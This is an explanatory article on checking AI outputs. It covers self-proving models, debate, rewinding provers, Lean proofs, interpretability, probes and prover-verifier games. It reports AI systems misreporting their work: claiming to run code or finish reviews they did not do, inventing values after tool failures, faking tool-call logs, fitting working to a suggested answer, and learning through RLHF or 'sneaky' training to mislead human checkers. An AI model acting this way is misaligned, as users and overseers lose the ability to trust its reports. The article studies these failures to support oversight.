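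*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses the term "proof of inference" for evidence that an output is what a given model produces for a given input. This can protect a customer from a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or from a faulty chip. But if the model miscalculates 4,837 × 7,629 as 36,801,473, a valid proof of inference confirms only that this is the model's answer.

### Models trained to prove their answers

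To show that an answer is right, the model has to produce evidence about the problem. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small models to do this for greatest common divisors. A model with 6.3 million parameters received two whole numbers up to 10,000. It had to return their greatest common divisor and two multipliers, such as 4 and −5, for which the multiplied numbers add up to that divisor. An ordinary program checked the result.

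They tried several ways of training the model and tested each on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Examples with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with proofs and steps of Euclid's algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second row shows that a model can often give the right answer without being able to prove it. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker would accept about 603, all of them right, and reject about 397, though 385 of those would also be right. A user who wanted only proved answers would lose more than a third of the model's right ones. If the training examples included the intermediate steps, the checker would reject only about 40 answers, 26 of them right.

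The models learned more than how to carry out the steps they had seen. Amit and colleagues varied how many steps of Euclid's algorithm the training examples showed, and every model proved its answers for more pairs of numbers than the algorithm could solve in that many steps.

Nobody needs a language model to find a greatest common divisor, because Euclid's algorithm never fails at it. The experiment matters because the checker's guarantee covers every pair of numbers and every model, including one trained to deceive it, whereas an accuracy of 99.8% is only an average. But somebody had to design that checker by hand, and Amit and colleagues had to train a model for this one task. As a next step, they suggest a single model that could satisfy many different checkers.

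They describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their method of rewarding accepted proofs. However, much of that training rewards a model for matching a known answer, so the model may learn to be right more often without learning to prove its answers to a user.

Other researchers have tried replacing the hand-made checker with a trained one, which could cover tasks that nobody knows how to check exactly. With a trained checker, however, the mathematical guarantees may no longer hold. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used language models as both prover and verifier and notes that the verifier may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones when a topic is near the limit of its knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, the verifier's verdicts were little better than chance.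 People make such mistakes too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that most work on verifying models' outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

### Debate and hidden flaws

Some answers have no exact checker because they depend on human judgement. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such cases. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and each exchange narrows the dispute until a person can settle it. For example, if one model writes a large program and another objects to it, the dispute may narrow to which version of a library a server uses, and a person can look that up.

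Debate can fail when a dishonest model splits an easy question into hard ones. For example, a computer can quickly tell that the number RSA-896 is not prime without finding its factors, which were unknown before September 2026. Suppose that, before then, a model claimed that the number was prime, divided the possible factors into four ranges and claimed that each range contained no factor. Its opponent would know that at least one of the claims about the ranges was false but would have to say which, and it could not do so without finding a factor. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in earlier experiments on debate.

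In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have the opponent (the estimator) give a probability that each part of the argument is correct, rather than point to the flaw. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimate was, and the prover loses if it named the wrong direction. The debate continues with the part it picked, and a person judges the final part.

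In the RSA-896 example, suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor. The estimator can assign each range a 75% chance of containing no factor. If the prover picks a range and challenges the 75% as too low, it is right three times in four and gains 0.25 each time, but it is wrong one time in four and loses 0.75. On average it gains nothing, because it has no better information than the estimator about where the factor is.

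Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. An honest prover that can answer all the parts of its own argument can win against any estimator if the argument is stable. For any dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without using much more computation than the prover. The researchers assume in both proofs that the person's final judgement is correct.

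An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. More precisely, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Even if a sixth of all the studies are flawed, the majority does not change. In this example, ρ is 4.

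Exact arithmetic is much less suitable. In a chain of *q* steps where one wrong step makes the result wrong, ρ is as large as *q*, and the method loses its advantage over checking the whole argument. The number of parts must also stay small, because the bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten.

These are theorems, and nobody has yet shown that real models learn to behave this way. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) for an argument with *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, which might be too small for training to pick up easily. The first version of the theorem, from 2025, also had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, and have since joined the paper as authors.

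### Rewinding the prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which argues for the truth. A user who distrusts AI models in general has no reason to assume this, so the researchers look for proofs that work with a single model, even if it is dishonest.

Such proofs cannot exist for every task that relies on human judgement. If a verdict depends on a million small judgements and any one of them could reverse it, the user has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements change. If that share is 10%, a false result requires more than 10% of the judgements to be false, and a random sample of 29 will include at least one false judgement 95% of the time. The user still needs evidence that the model combined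 the judgements correctly.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, found a more efficient way to get that evidence. The model prepares a long coded record of its whole calculation, and the user asks to see only a few symbols of it. A dishonest model could make up each symbol to fit the questions already asked. To prevent this, the user saves a copy of the model's state once the record is ready, asks one question, and restores the saved state before asking the next. The model answers each question without access to the others, so its answers have to come from a single fixed record.

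Guan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A weak classifier used only six pixels of an image at a time and was right 59.4% of the time. The task was to determine whether most of its answers on many random sets of six pixels supported a particular digit. With 67 million sets, the verifier consulted the classifier only about 80 times to reduce the chance of accepting a wrong result to about one in a trillion. Compared with calculating the result directly, the verifier took about an eighth of the time, but the prover took about 60 times as long. With fewer than about seven million sets, calculating the result directly was faster than verifying it.

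The experiment measured how much work it takes to check honest provers, while the claim that the method protects against dishonest ones rests on the theorem. Guan and colleagues also chose 50 images for which the majority was fairly clear, so their results do not show how many real tasks are robust. They concede that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority from about as many samples without any prover. The method is meant for tasks that process the judgements further or use earlier judgements to choose later questions.

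The method also requires that the model have no memory outside the saved state. A model that could save the earlier questions to a file, or send them to another model, could retrieve them after the user restored it. The user therefore has to control the machine the model runs on, and customers of commercial chatbots do not.

In return, the method does not rely on cryptography. Other practical systems often assume that certain problems are too hard for a dishonest prover to solve, and AI is starting to overturn beliefs about which problems are hard. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve.

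### Proofs that a computer checks

Experts can miss errors in a mathematical proof, as they did with the first theorem on prover-estimator debate. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its kernel, a small core program, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The user can let any AI system write the proof, because the kernel rejects it if a step fails.

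*Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that writes such proofs for Lean. Its simplest example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A language model first translates this into Lean's notation:

∀ m n : ℕ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n)

In words, the sum of any two even natural numbers *m* and *n* is also even. Another model then writes a proof, which can use the fact that an even number is some number added to itself. If *m* = *r* + *r* and *n* = *s* + *s*, then *m* + *n* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), which is also a number added to itself. The kernel only has to check these few steps, whereas testing pairs of even numbers one by one could never prove the statement, because there are infinitely many pairs.

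For harder claims, the system may fail many times. If every attempt fails, it splits the problem into smaller ones, such as the five it used to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The failures do no harm because the kernel rejects each one. A weaker check, such as casting out nines, would eventually let a wrong answer through. A tool that kept trying unrelated wrong answers would need only about nine attempts to pass it.

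This kind of checking became much more important in 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous open problems with arguments that few people could have checked quickly by reading them. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof that Lean had checked. In November, according to Eisele, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, and that proof also has a Lean version.

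The kernel could have a bug. Cook considers this very unlikely to matter, because experts have put hundreds of years of work into Rocq, and a false proof would have to contain exactly the kind of mistake the bug lets through. An AI system that tries a huge number of proofs is more likely than a person to stumble on such a proof, but a second, independently written kernel can also check it.

For a single product such as 4,837 × 7,629, a proof assistant offers little more than a second calculator would, because checking the proof means doing the multiplication.

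### Whether the tool proved the right thing

Cook thinks a user is far more likely to have proved the wrong statement than to have hit a bug in the proof assistant. The system in *Gödel's Poetry* checks that its translation follows Lean's grammar and uses each symbol on the right kind of object. But a translation with *m* × *n* instead of *m* + *n* would pass both tests. Lean would then accept a correct proof that the product of two even numbers is even, when the user had asked about the sum.

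Some mistranslations are much harder to see. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI system to prove that accounting software never shows a negative balance, and the system defines the balance as income minus costs in natural numbers. The proof is easy and Lean accepts it, but under this definition a shop with an income of 5 and costs of 7 has a balance of 0 instead of -2. To notice this, the shopkeeper would have to know how Lean subtracts, or ask the system what the balance is when costs exceed income.

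The user must also look for gaps in the proof. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and accepts the file with only a warning. A file can also introduce new axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, so this is easy to check for users who know how. Reading the definitions takes more skill. Someone who wants to rely on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis can skip the proof, but has to understand how the Lean version defines an algorithm and its running time.

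Simple certificates leave the same kind of judgement to the user. Suppose one machine needs servicing every 252 days and another every 198 days, and a mechanic has serviced both today. The owner wants to know when both will next be due on the same day. The tool returns 18, with the equation from the beginning of this section. The equation is correct and 18 divides both numbers, but the owner needed the least common multiple, which is 2,772. The certificate doesn't reveal the mistake, though the owner might notice that neither machine is due in 18 days.

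## What the tool says about its own work

If the user asks, a language model will also report how it reached an answer, whether it checked the result and how sure it is. The user can test the steps it writes out, but has to either believe its claims about what happened inside the model or check them against another source.

### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds two numbers. When asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answered 95. When asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

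The researchers traced a quite different process inside the model. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, giving a sum near 92. Another path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. These paths resemble the size and last-digit checks described earlier, but the model used them to produce the answer.

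Reading such paths directly is hard because each artificial neuron in a model takes part in many unrelated calculations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a way round this. They train a stand-in for part of the model, built from millions of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. They work out what a feature represents by looking at which inputs activate it. For addition, they run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the weak connections.

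What remains describes the stand-in model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original. For example, the feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted 1995 (1959 + 36) as the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

This is good evidence about one feature, but the method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. The stand-in can reach the same output as the model through different steps, and the method doesn't explain why the model draws on some earlier words and not others. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), interpreting a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours, so nobody could do this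 for every answer in a spreadsheet. One sum also doesn't show how often models misdescribe their arithmetic.

The addition example shows that a model can describe its work falsely without intending to deceive. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but developed its own way of adding during training. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method.

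### Working that the user can test

The model's explanation was probably wrong about how the model added 36 and 59, but it was a valid proof that the sum is 95. Anyone can confirm the answer by following the steps, without knowing how the model reached it.

The same applies to longer calculations. Suppose a tool gives 36,801,473 for 4,837 × 7,629 and shows this working:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
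| 4,837 × 7,000 | 33,859,000 |
| 4,837 × 600 | 2,902,200 |
| 4,837 × 20 | 96,740 |
| 4,837 × 9 | 43,533 |

The four results add up to 36,901,473, so the tool made its mistake in the final addition. The user only has to know how to add to find this. Checking the other lines as well takes sixteen single-digit products, as many as doing the multiplication, so the working reduces the skill the user needs more than the time. Casting out nines on each line is quicker and shows roughly where an error is.

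A model can invent a step to fit an answer, so the user has to test the steps that matter. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that somebody had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 ÷ 5. The researchers found no sign that it had calculated a cosine, and when they suggested a different answer, the working changed to match. In an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, the model calculated the root and did not change it to fit the suggested answer.

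A user who checked only that 0.8 × 5 = 4 would have accepted the invented working. A calculator set to radians gives about 0.755 for the cosine, not 0.8, so a user could catch the invented value without looking inside the model.

### Claims about completed work

When a model writes that it ran a program or checked its answer twice, the user has no step to test. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (Transluce, April 2025), reports that the OpenAI model claimed to have run code when it had no way of running any. In one case it gave a number divisible by 3 as a prime. A user could catch that error by adding up the digits, as in casting out nines, but would have had less reason to try if they believed that code had produced the number.

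Newer models still overstate the work they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five tasks that each involved reviewing a set of files, and compared the models' final reports with records of what they had opened. A file counted as read if the model had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the models left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. Of those 774 runs, they claimed a complete review in 409, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152.

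The other 366 runs did cover every file. Even if all of those reports claimed a complete review, fewer than half of such claims (366 of 775) would have been true. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and models that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for models that had opened every file. But Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work.

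*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions in which an AI agent described its work. In 162 of them (37%), the records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged, most overstated the agent's success. For example, one agent added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction to create a table, because each instruction began with a comment. The user found out when the same errors came back.

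A false claim about the work does not always mean a bad result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found false claims of completion even in runs that passed all of its tests. Some claims are also more doubtful than others. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined agents' reports on building and improving other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial work. By the rule of three, the error rate for such admissions could still be as high as about 14%, but it makes sense that they are more reliable, since a tool seldom looks better for reporting a failure that did not happen. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models to make more such admissions.

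### Logs of what the model did

A language model can pass work to other programs, such as a calculator or a database. The software around the model can log each of these requests, known as tool calls, and its result. The user can then check the log to see whether a calculation took place.

The log has to come from that software, because a model can write text that looks like a request and its result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs in which commercial models had made no successful request. In 462 of them, the model wrote the request and the final answer in one go. The surrounding software took the final answer as the end of the task and never ran the request, so the "result" was only the model's prediction. The software was partly at fault. Qwen2.5-14B made real requests in 61% of runs with this setup and in 93.5% with the model's built-in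 method for making them.

A genuine log entry doesn't prove that the answer is right. The model may miscopy the result, as Bie and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the other program may return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that it could get only from another program, such as an account balance, and made sure that the program always returned an unusable answer.

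The model never misled the user when the program reported an error. But it often invented a value, passed on an unusable one or gave a false reason for not answering when the program reported success and the value was missing, corrupted or out of date. It did so in 45% of cases where the program returned the word "redacted" instead of the value. The log would have recorded all these requests as successful, so the user also has to check what the program returned.

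To check the answer to 4,837 × 7,629, the user looks for both numbers in the request, which also catches a mistyped number, and compares the returned product with the answer. With software, the user also has to check which version ran. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

The model must also be unable to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. The agents expected somebody to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked requests.

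Few users will read a long log, but another model can compare it with the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this with GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim. On 419 real reports it scored 93%, the average of its accuracy on reports with such claims and on reports without them. The same model scored about 80% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

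### Tracing a figure to its source

Even with an accurate log, a user may not be able to tell which calculation a figure came from. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on papers written by AI agents, distinguishes numbers that nobody calculated from numbers that an agent calculated but reported for the wrong experiment. Checking whether a number appears in the log easily exposes the first kind but misses the second, because those numbers are in the log too.

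Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, designed a chatbot that links each figure to the steps behind it. In their example, the chatbot analyses visits to an online shop from mobile phones in South Africa and reports that 31.3% of visitors give up between putting something in a basket and starting to pay. When the user points at that figure, the chatbot shows that 67.3% of all visitors put something in a basket, 36% started to pay, and 31.3% is the difference. The figure is therefore a share of all visitors, and nearly half of those who put something in a basket gave up.

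Law and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with 90 people who did some data analysis at work. Each participant rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 to +3. A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw program code with its output, and a third also saw the analysis steps in plain language.

In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. Two misreported a correct result. One of them gave 1,844 times as "over 2,000 times". The other two came from an analysis with a missing step. One of these claimed to give the share of visits from email for people aged 45 to 70, but the figure covered all ages. The table shows the average ratings.

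| What people saw | Six correct statements | Four wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Analysis steps, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People with no further information rated the wrong statements at least as highly as the correct ones, as one would expect of plausible answers. The low rating in the last row mainly shows that people believe a red mark, rather than that the linked steps help, because the researchers had already marked the errors in red for that group. In real use, a second AI agent would have to find the errors, and it could miss some. Participants also rated only how accurate each statement seemed, so the experiment does not show how many errors they would have caught.

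The group that saw code gives better evidence, because nobody had marked the errors for them. Although 16 of the 30 had little or no programming experience, the group still rated the wrong statements far lower than people who saw only the statements did. But their average rating for the wrong statements was near zero, which suggests that they were unsure or disagreed with one another. In the first experiment, where every statement was correct, showing code raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.44, so code can also reassure people who may not be able to follow it.

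### Stated confidence

A tool's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% certain are right. But a tool that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help the user find the wrong answers. For that, the user needs the confidence to be lower when the answer is wrong.

The confidence of the AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested in 2025 was a partial guide to its errors. The tool was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident, compared with about 92% of the other 1,638. But because the second group was so much larger, it contained about 125 of the 236 errors, so a user who checked only the first group would have missed more than half of them.

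A tool that always calculates 7 × 9 as 53 may report as much confidence in that answer as in its answer to 7 × 8. Casting out nines catches the resulting error in 4,837 × 7,629 regardless of the confidence the tool reports.

Users can test a tool's stated confidence by checking a sample of the answers to which it gives the same figure. Supporting a claim of 99% would take about 300 checks without a mistake. Until then, it is safer to use low confidence as a reason to check an answer than to accept an answer because the tool reports high confidence.

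A narrower question can get a more reliable reply. Sethi and colleagues added a sentence to their instructions requiring the model to state whether it had obtained the data before it answered. Misleading replies fell from 97 in 688 to 6, and the stated status was accurate more than 99% of the time. The model could answer this question from the text it already had, but to check a product it would have to calculate the product correctly.

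### Signs of error inside the model

A model's internal activity may reveal an error that its answer does not. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for signs of errors inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. They used probes, small programs trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity.

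Researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the equals sign, just before it wrote its answer. One probe used this activity to predict the first digit the model would write, and another to predict the first digit of the correct answer. The simplest design arranged the ten digits in a circle, like hours on a clock, and used the angle to identify the digit. If the two probes disagreed, the answer was probably wrong. Most versions predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's first digit was right.

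So the model's activity often contained information about the correct digit even when the model was about to write a wrong one. The probe might instead have learned to do the addition itself. Sun and colleagues think this is unlikely, because probes could recover the two numbers from an early stage of the model's processing but could predict the correct sum only from later stages. They conclude only that the model holds partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe learns to refine.

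The probe's 90% accuracy would mean much less in ordinary use, because half of the answers in the test were wrong by design. If the model got only 1% of its sums wrong, a probe that was right 90% of the time on both right and wrong answers would raise eleven false alarms for every real one. The probe would also miss any error that came after a correct first digit.

To train the probes, the researchers needed the correct answer to every sum. Any computer can supply these answers, but a user with a computer can also check the model's sums directly. A probe would be more useful if people could train it on problems with known answers and then apply it to problems without them. Sun and colleagues took a small step in this direction by applying probes trained on bare sums to the steps of word problems, where the probes' accuracy stayed above 80%. When they asked the model to redo the steps that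 the probes had flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and made no errors in the right ones.

But those word problems also needed only addition and were given to the same model. Another model would need its own probes, and multiplication might leave different traces. If a model had learned a wrong fact, such as 7 × 9 = 53, its activity might contain no trace of the right answer for a probe to find. The user also needs access to the model's internal activity, which chatbot companies do not usually provide.

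## What happens when a tool is trained to pass its checks

The plausibility of an answer is some evidence that it is right, because many mistakes produce answers that look odd. But companies now train language models partly on people's approval of their answers. A model can get more approval by being right more often or by making mistakes that are harder to see, and harder-to-see mistakes make plausibility weaker evidence.

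### What approval is worth

Suppose a tool is right with probability *a*, and the user accepts a share *s* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones. (The first section used some of these letters differently, to find the share of accepted answers that are wrong.) The share of accepted answers that are right is

*as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

With *a* = 0.9, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.3, the user accepts 88.5% of all answers, and 96.6% of those are right. Suppose training only makes wrong answers more convincing, so *f* rises to 0.8. The user then accepts 93.5% of answers, but only 91.4% of those are right, compared with 90% if the user accepted every answer without checking.

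The tool's developers may see only the approval rate. If they assumed that *f* was still 0.3, they would conclude that accuracy had risen from 90% to 97.7%, although it had not changed. Most of the user's rejections are also now mistaken. Out of 1,000 answers, the user used to reject 70 wrong ones and 45 right ones, but now rejects 20 wrong ones and the same 45 right ones.

Odds show the effect of the check more directly. Before the user looks at an answer, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. Accepting it multiplies those odds by *s*/*f*, which is about 3.2 before training and 1.2 after. If *f* exceeded *s*, an accepted answer would be less likely to be right than one picked at random.

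### Training on human approval

The usual way to train a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes errors harder to catch.

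One small model was trained to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question about it and argue for its choice. Another was trained to write short programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw output from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

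Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
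|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while accuracy hardly changed. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become lazier. Because those programs were harder to read, the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, the later program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier program had passed 58.3%.

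Looking inside the model did not help either. A probe that almost perfectly detected flaws planted in another model's programs did little better than guessing on this model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only right answers and programs that passed every test, accuracy improved and false acceptances rose much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and found serious faults in the question-answering experiments. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model was never given the passages. The model being trained therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate, and the reward model could reward only arguments that sounded good.

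Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with full passages, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the short passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not ask people to judge the new answers, and they did not repeat the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

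They accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiments probably exaggerate the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often cannot check everything. The objection is convincing as a criticism of how companies train models, since a company would normally supply the passage. But the faulty experiment closely resembles the situation of a user who cannot multiply. Such a user approves 36,801,473 as readily as 36,901,473, so their approval cannot reward accuracy either.

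### Explanations that persuade

A persuasive explanation does no harm if it raises *s* enough to make up for the rise in *f*. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured both on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but could not be expected to solve such problems. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. The table shows three of the groups, and its last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

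| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, though the increase was larger for right answers than for wrong ones. Only the two-sided argument made people noticeably less likely to accept wrong answers, and even that difference could be due to chance because each group had only about 100 wrong answers. Even in the best group, about 41% of the answers people accepted were wrong.

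### Prover-verifier games

Researchers at OpenAI have also tried to train models to write explanations that convince a checker only when the answer is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this work, which used grade-school arithmetic problems.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that a model rewarded only for right final answers became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained versions. So rewarding correctness alone can also make a tool harder to check, even if it makes the tool better.

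The alternative was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture of the prover's earlier attempts.
2. The prover received an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

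The sneaky solutions then went into the verifier's next set of training examples, so old tricks stopped working. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. Casting out nines misses this error, because 36 is 9 less than 45, but checking the last digit catches it. After three rounds, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and made the father 75. All the arithmetic in that solution is correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by going back to the question.

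Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small verifier's scores. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

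The model gained about half as much accuracy from the prover-verifier game as it could have from training on right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final scores of 60% with the game and 80% with right answers alone. The verifier also had to be a suitable size. Training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

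The game also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which solutions should earn the helpful reward. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. In early rounds, the prover's accuracy collapsed to below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally delayed the collapse, but there was no good evidence that people found the solutions easier to judge.

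Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. In their tests, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were right. In their own version of the original game, the prover got only 22.3% right, perhaps partly because it could not reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily.

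Any of this training should make the tool's solutions easier to check, but the user still has to check them. Unlike the proofs from self-proving models, these solutions come with no guarantee against a wrong answer.

### When the tool knows something the checker does not

A person who rewards a tool for its answers may be unable to judge an answer even if they are more capable than the tool. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes this as a problem of missing knowledge, because the tool may have worked out something while choosing its answer that the answer does not show.

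Suppose a tool is asked to solve a large sudoku with many solutions, and it hands over only part of the grid. The overseer wants to reward partial grids that belong to a full solution. They can easily check that no digit repeats in any row, column or box, but a partial grid can pass this check and still be impossible to complete. The overseer can also solve the puzzle independently, but their solution will probably differ from the tool's even if both are correct. If the overseer rewards every partial grid without repeated digits, the tool gets no extra reward for solving the puzzle.

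A comment on the page points out that the tool could justify its answer in this case by handing over the full grid as a certificate, and the overseer could reward it for doing so. But some good answers have no short certificate. Arbital gives the example of a cat picture that must not contain a hidden message. Showing how to decode a message would prove that the picture contains one, but there may be no short way to prove that it contains none.

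The same difficulty could affect a spot check. If a user asks the tool to choose 50 of its 10,000 answers at random, any list of 50 could have come from a fair draw. The user cannot tell whether the tool chose fairly or picked answers it had already confirmed, so the user cannot reward only fair choices. For spot checks, the user can solve this by choosing the answers with dice, but many tasks have no similar solution.

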